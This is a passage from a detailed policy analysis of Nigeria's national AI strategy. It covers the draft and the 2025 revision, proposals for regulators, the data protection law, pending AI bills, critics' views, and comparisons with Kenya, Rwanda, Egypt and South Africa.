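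The ethics assessment fits this case badly. The model is already on the market when the clinic's project begins, and it has no single use to assess. The clinic can check whether its chatbot gives safe medical advice, but it can't easily find out whether the same model helps people write malicious software, and it has little reason to try. Hundreds of organisations might assess their own uses of one model without anyone in Nigeria testing the model itself.

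Data protection law helps with part of the problem. Izuogu (2026), in *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy*, explains that companies that collect data, develop models or use them may each have duties under the Nigeria Data Protection Act. These duties depend on whether a company decides how and why to process personal data or processes it for someone else. Some are hard to carry out. To erase a person's data from a trained model, a developer may have to retrain the model or, in an extreme case, delete it, and a clinic using a foreign company's model can do neither. Izuogu is writing about the 2025 strategy and finds that it still doesn't explain in enough detail how the Act's duties apply to AI. Some risks, such as a model helping someone plan a cyberattack, also don't arise mainly from how the model handles personal data.

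Nigeria has more leverage as a buyer than as a regulator. Buza and Taha report that since February 2025, federal bodies have needed NITDA's approval to buy AI systems worth 10 million naira (about $7,300) or more. Madueke wants contracts to guarantee that the government can inspect such systems, and wants officials with the skills to test them. A developer that would ignore a regulator's letter might accept these terms to win a contract, but they would not protect Nigerians who use its model privately.

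### Babalola's objections and the case for a new body

Babalola's first objection on privacy is to the draft's statement on page 12 that the Data Protection Act "does not particularly address AI-related data concepts". He calls this somewhat misleading, because most AI systems process personal data and section 37 of the Act deals directly with automated decisions. The Act also governs consent, accuracy, security breaches, the reuse of data for new purposes and how long organisations may keep it.

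He is right, and the mistake matters because the draft strategy proposes a scheme for judging AI systems without mentioning the section of Nigerian law that already deals with automated decisions. For the sentence, it cites a Dataphyte newsletter instead of the Act. The draft is better on pages 15 and 16, where it connects the Act's rules on data minimisation, individual rights and transparency to AI.

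Babalola also points out that the draft promises privacy as an outcome on page 39 but omits it from the suggested principles on page 40. This criticism is accurate but a little harsh, since "responsible data governance" could include privacy, and the general guiding principles on page 25 name privacy, consent and data minimisation. Still, privacy deserves its own place on the list, because an organisation can keep its data accurate, secure and well organised and use it to spy on people. Babalola further asks whether the principles would be enforceable law, which the draft does not say.

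He says he isn't particularly against a new regulator but doubts that Nigeria can justify the cost. The Data Protection Commission was "cash-starved" when he wrote, because the ministry and other agencies had yet to give it the money that section 19 of the Act prescribes. He thinks giving the job to NCAIR would be cheaper and more efficient.

The case for a dedicated regulator rests on the limits of the Data Protection Commission's powers. In *Nigeria: Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), an opinion article on allAfrica, Godwin Agaba Ochube argues that the Act governs how data is handled but not what AI systems do with it, so profiling, bias and discrimination largely escape enforcement. He overstates this, since section 37 expressly covers profiling. But the Act does leave a gap when an AI system does harm without using personal data, as a faulty program in a power station might. A dedicated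 body could also employ the few people in government who can test advanced models, so that each regulator would not have to find its own.

NCAIR would be a poor choice for this work. It exists to promote AI research and use, and it helps to build AI products. In May 2026 the government launched GovGuide Nigeria, a public services assistant that works in four languages. According to Madueke, the company Publica AI built it with the ministry, NCAIR and Meta. If GovGuide gave people wrong advice about their benefits, NCAIR would have to investigate its own project.

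However, another regulator would need more than a budget, because its rules could overlap with existing ones. In July 2026 the government halted enforcement of overlapping rules for internet platforms until it had a unified policy (Eleanya, 2026, *Nigeria pauses Internet platform rules pending unified digital policy*). It would be better to fund the Data Protection Commission first, because it already has a law to enforce, and then create a small AI body for the cases that existing regulators cannot handle.

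### What had come of the proposals by late 2026

Neither body existed in July 2026, when Buza and Taha's information was current. They write that the government still "aims to establish" the expert group, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

Accounts differ on whether another body, the National AI Trust, already exists. Buza and Taha write that the government established it in February 2025 with ten members, a mix of AI experts and ministers. But Tijani launched his "vision" for a National AI Trust in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*), and in September Madueke still called it "proposed". Perhaps the government appointed a panel in 2025 and now wants to turn it into a permanent institution. In Madueke's account, the Trust would guide AI adoption and investment as well as responsible innovation, so it is a different body from the ethics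 group. Madueke asks who would then oversee AI in the public sector.

The most concrete progress came from data protection law. Besides setting rules on testing and monitoring, the directive of September 2025 requires organisations to build safeguards into AI systems and to assess how high-risk processing, including profiling and automated decisions, would affect data protection before they begin it. This assessment closely resembles the draft's ethics assessment but, unlike it, is binding. The lender would have to assess its scoring software under these rules. The foreign developer's duties would depend on its role in handling personal data.

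Parliament has been slower. Three bills would create the kind of regulation that pillar 5 describes:

| Bill | Chamber and date | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| HB 1810 | House of Representatives, October 2024 | Create a National AI Regulatory Authority to enforce policies and standards, and an institute for AI and robotics |
| SB 731 | Senate, February 2025 | Create a National AI Commission as a standalone regulator |
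| HB 2567 | House of Representatives, October 2025 | Set rules for the ethical development, deployment and governance of AI |

All three bills were still before the National Assembly in July 2026, and there was no sign by early December that any had passed. HB 1810 combines four proposals. A 2021 bill for an AI and robotics agency never completed its passage.

A fourth bill, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, may overtake them. It mainly gives electronic contracts and records the same legal force as paper ones, but it would also make NITDA the regulator of AI. According to Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, NITDA could audit companies, order corrections, suspend AI systems that pose an imminent risk, and impose fines of up to 10 million naira or 2% of a company's yearly revenue in Nigeria. The draft strategy includes none of these powers. For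 a foreign developer that earns little in Nigeria, such a fine would be trivial and suspension the more serious threat.

In July 2026 Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the committee responsible, said the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks. THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) also reports that he said it would apply to service providers outside Nigeria. Buza and Taha record only a first reading, in July 2024. No report of the bill's passage had appeared by early December 2026.

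If the bill passes, Nigeria will have an AI regulator with a legal basis and penalties, but it will be NITDA, an agency of the ministry, rather than the independent body that the draft proposed. According to Madueke, NITDA's plans for AI include having generative models write first drafts of regulations.

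## Reception, revision and comparison with other African strategies

Most of the lawyers, researchers and journalists who wrote about Nigeria's AI strategy welcomed it, then asked how the government would pay for it or enforce it. Some wrote about the draft and others about the 2025 strategy, and not all distinguished between the two.

### Praise and criticism

The technology site Techpoint Africa called the draft a "bold attempt" to move Nigeria from the margins of AI towards leadership. The law firm Olaniwun Ajayi also viewed it favourably, but Babalola thought it was unclear about money and weak on privacy. Adaramola picked out the plans for national principles, a regulator and a risk framework as crucial.

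Izuogu gives the most detailed legal assessment of the 2025 strategy. He calls it a "strong and timely policy foundation" and approves of its treatment of AI as a technology for the whole economy. He is also listed as a contributor, so his criticism is more telling than his praise. He wants organisations to make a written check before they train a model on personal data collected for another purpose. A hospital with treatment records, for instance, would have to consider how closely the new use relates to treatment, what patients would expect and how it could affect them. If the two purposes did not fit, the hospital would need a new legal basis or could not use the records for training. He also asks for rules on sending data abroad and for heavier duties on riskier systems.

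Other critics focused on money and enforcement. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, praised the wide participation in drafting but called funding the weakest area because the strategy had no budget lines and relied on outside partners. Okeke (2025), in *How the Implementation of Nigeria's National AI Strategy Will Transform the Country's AI Landscape*, was optimistic about local needs and skills but worried about the lack of detailed timelines and funding mechanisms. Ochube (2026), in *Ambition without architecture*, expects the absence of binding AI law to cause escalating harm across Nigerian society.

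The warmest praise from industry comes from people who helped write the strategy. Olubayo Adekanmbi, founder and head of Data Science Nigeria, calls it "a credible national framework" in his preface to NCAIR's official progress review, *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026). His organisation has nine entries on the strategy's contributor list, two of them for him.

According to the review, AI skills programmes have reached more than 700,000 Nigerians, and investors have committed over $1.85 billion, mostly for data centres. Tijani reasonably cautions in his foreword that the strategy did not cause everything in the review. Microsoft's training accounts for half of the 700,000. Even if all 700,000 now have useful AI skills, they amount to less than 4% of the nearly 20 million young workers implied by the draft's 70% target. The review also says that the 3 Million Technical Talent scheme is on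 course to train three million people, but its own figures, 135,000 trained and 1.8 million more in the pipeline, add up to less than two million.

### When Nigeria adopted the strategy

Published dates for the strategy's adoption differ by more than a year. The website AI Directory gives 29 August 2024, but by then the ministry had released only a consultation draft.

Nigeria officially launched the strategy on 15 April 2025. Tijani announced the launch in Lagos at the unveiling of the Nigeria Artificial Intelligence Collective, a network that would support the strategy's implementation (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*). Luminate, a sponsor of the 2024 workshop, gave the Collective $1.5 million, according to NCAIR.

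The ministry published the revised text on 19 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the strategy as "adopted" from that date in its entry *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. But on 26 March 2026, Tech Economy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026), a story about Tijani's plans, reported that the strategy was ready for rollout and that final approval was still expected from the National Assembly.

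A month later, NCAIR celebrated two years of the strategy in a review, counting from the April 2024 workshop. In his foreword, Tijani calls the strategy a "living framework" and does not mention any approval still to come. Tech and Biz quotes NITDA's director general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, as saying that Nigeria was moving from making AI policy to carrying it out. He said the next phase would bring guidelines and regulatory frameworks, so the government still had to write at least some of the rules.

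These reports can be reconciled, because a ministry can publish a strategy and act on it without a vote in the National Assembly, which is enough for a database to record it as adopted. A vote of approval would not make the strategy law, but it could help the ministry get money, since the Assembly passes the federal budget. Tech Economy may also have confused the strategy with the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which does need a vote.

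In August 2026, Buza and Taha counted Nigeria among the African countries that have adopted an AI strategy and described Nigeria's as non-binding. No Assembly vote on it had been reported by early December 2026. The 2025 strategy is therefore best described as a ministry policy that officials are already carrying out but that does not bind anyone outside government.

Sources also disagree about the status of Algeria's AI strategy. Onunwa and Shehu write that Algeria formally adopted it in December 2024, while Buza and Taha say it is still being drafted.

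### What the revision changed

The 2025 strategy is longer than the draft, at 80 pages, and covers 2025 to 2029 instead of 2024 to 2028. Buza and Taha count 34 measures in it, against 32 in the draft, though a different way of counting could explain the difference.

Much of the draft's substance survived in the 2025 strategy, which the OECD's database describes in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). The entry includes the same three objectives and five pillars, the AI Ethics Expert Group, the independent regulator, the plan for a risk management framework, the 70% target and the cut of five percentage points in unemployment. Buza and Taha describe the skills in the target as "foundational AI competencies", which sounds easier to achieve than the draft's "AI-related skills and knowledge". The OECD's entry still has "AI-related skills", so the ministry may not have lowered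 the standard.

The risk chapter in NCAIR's published text probably draws on the same sources as the draft. The sources that the draft cites in that chapter have the same numbers in the published reference list, and every access date from entry 30 to the end of the list is 13 June 2024, fifteen months before publication. The chapter needed newer sources, because developers released much more capable models during those months and the first *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that followed from the Bletchley summit, came out in January 2025.

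The draft's chapter on implementation is empty. The OECD's entry says that a mechanism exists to monitor progress, but does not describe it or mention a budget. It also says that the government plans an evaluation but has not yet carried one out. Nigeria's contact point submitted the entry, and an OECD analyst then updated it.

### Regulators, budgets and monitoring in other countries

Kenya, Egypt, Rwanda and South Africa have faced the same choices as Nigeria. The table combines the assessments of Onunwa and Shehu with those of Buza and Taha.

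| Policy | Regulator or lead body | Budget | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, draft of 2024 | Independent regulator proposed | None | A heading with no text |
| Rwanda, policy of 2023 | Ministry leads; a Responsible AI Office planned | Need put at $76.5 million over five years; no budget line | Brief mention |
| Kenya, strategy of 2025 | Ministry leads; a 2026 bill would create an AI Commissioner | 152 billion shillings (about $1.1 billion) by 2030 | No clear reporting system |
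| Egypt, strategy of 2025 | National council, chaired by a minister | Possible sources of finance; no budget lines | Indicators for one, three and five years |
| South Africa, framework of 2024 | Ministry leads, with an advisory council | 98.5 million rand for research in 2025/26 | Promised, without indicators |

Nigeria's draft does well on regulation, at least on paper, because the strategy itself proposes an independent regulator. Kenya has left that to a bill, which Buza and Taha date to February 2026. The bill would require companies to assess risks and human rights impacts, keep records of their AI systems and ensure human oversight of them.

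South Africa went furthest in a later policy, which proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority. The government withdrew the policy after some of its cited sources turned out not to exist. None of the nine countries that Buza and Taha compare had passed a comprehensive AI law by July 2026.

Kenya is far ahead on funding, but its budget is mainly for infrastructure and so is weak evidence of its ability to oversee AI. Senegal costed its plan at about $46 million for 2024 to 2028, and Ethiopia gave its AI institute about $7.7 million in its July 2025 budget, according to Onunwa and Shehu. Nigeria also spends public money on related work, including 12 billion naira (roughly $9 million) listed in NCAIR's review for research clusters on the digital economy.

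Egypt's indicators would be the easiest thing for Nigeria to copy. Deciding what the government should have achieved after one, three and five years takes little effort, and would have filled one of the four empty headings on page 44 of the ministry's draft.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, gives member states a framework for developing and governing AI but leaves it to them to set up and fund regulators. In April 2025, delegates at a summit in Rwanda signed a declaration committing to an Africa AI Council and an Africa AI Fund. Nigeria is one of the council's first 15 members, according to NCAIR.

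### Ethics in Nigeria, growth in Rwanda?

Economic growth is the first of the draft strategy's three objectives, and 23 of its 32 measures are meant to bring more AI into Nigeria. People who compare Nigeria with Rwanda often say that Nigeria stresses ethics and governance while Rwanda stresses growth, but the draft doesn't support that description of Nigeria.

Rwanda's policy doesn't fit the second half very well either. Onunwa and Shehu note that it covers "Ethical Commitment and International Alignment" and plans national ethics guidelines. They consider ethics one of its better areas, but add that its safeguards are not yet law. They make a similar point about Nigeria, where the ethical guidance has no enforcement mechanism.

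Nigeria's draft proposes a regulator that would enforce ethical standards, whereas Rwanda's cabinet has approved a National AI Agency to promote the development and adoption of AI. In practice the two countries look more alike, because Nigeria has not created its regulator and the body it already has, NCAIR, also exists largely to promote AI.

### Severe and catastrophic risks

Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Egypt and South Africa did not. The signatures have had little visible effect at home. Buza and Taha review the AI bodies that nine African countries have created or proposed, and describe none as responsible for testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

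Some proposals could still help. Kenya's bill would require safeguards for the robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems. A Moroccan bill goes further. It would ban systems that pose unacceptable risks and require organisations to get authorisation before using AI in critical infrastructure. An authorisation rule could stop a power company from handing control of its grid to an untested system, but it would do less to stop someone from using a foreign model to plan an attack on the grid.

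South Africa's 2024 framework includes safety among its twelve pillars, alongside ethics and explainability. Nigeria's draft mentions safety among its suggested ethical principles but contains no measures against existential risk.

Nigeria has taken some small steps outside the strategy. According to NCAIR's review, the country contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the group AI Safety Nigeria is building local expertise through education. Both efforts could produce people who understand advanced models, and a future regulator would need them. Neither yet gives the government a way to check a model before Nigerians start using it.

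### Two scorings of Nigeria

Onunwa and Shehu gave Nigeria 18 points out of 24 in October 2025. They scored 20 African countries on twelve criteria in four groups:

- Policy design: whether the country has a final strategy, how specific it is, and which institution is in charge.
- Implementation: budget, public participation and projects under way.
- Governance: law, ethics and monitoring.
- External engagement: regional cooperation, international cooperation and foreign investment in AI.

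Egypt and Ethiopia came top with 20. Kenya and South Africa got 19, Ghana 17 and Rwanda 16.

The report links to the August 2024 draft as Nigeria's strategy, although the ministry had published the revised version a month before the report. The score therefore mostly reflects the draft and projects such as N-ATLAS, a government-backed language model for Nigerian languages.

The scoring method helps explain why the scores are close together. If each criterion carries two points, as the total suggests, a country can earn as much for foreign partnerships and investment as for law, ethics and monitoring combined. Kenya had a budget of over a billion dollars and Nigeria had none, but Kenya finished only one point ahead. No criterion covers severe risks, so a country could score all 24 points without a plan for them.

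Nigeria ranked 38th of 135 countries in the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in July 2026, with 45.93 points out of 100. It ranked first in Africa, ahead of Egypt. In the 2024 edition it ranked 80th, with 7.21 points. Odoh (2026), in *Nigeria Ranks Africa's First On Global AI Ranking Index*, reported these figures from a statement by Tijani's media aide. According to TechCabal, the ranking makes Nigeria more attractive to AI investors and skilled workers.

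The index comes from the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in Cape Town, which says that more than 150 researchers collected and checked over 100,000 data points of evidence. They looked at government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups under five headings: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. For this edition, they considered the 2025 strategy. *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*, by the Nigerian civil society group Media Rights Agenda, reports that Nigeria earned recognition for its work on AI literacy and children's rights online, but that the index also calls for a stronger framework.

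This exercise is broader and better documented than the twelve-point scoring, and it focuses more on people's rights. Nigeria's rise of 42 places does not mean that protection for Nigerians has improved as much, because a country can gain points for policies it has only just published and for work by groups outside government. The Center has a slight connection to the strategy, as one of its staff, Fola Adeleke, is listed as a contributor.

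The Global Center on AI Governance warns in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* that laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to protect human rights. Nigeria fits that pattern because it has a strategy but not yet the regulator.
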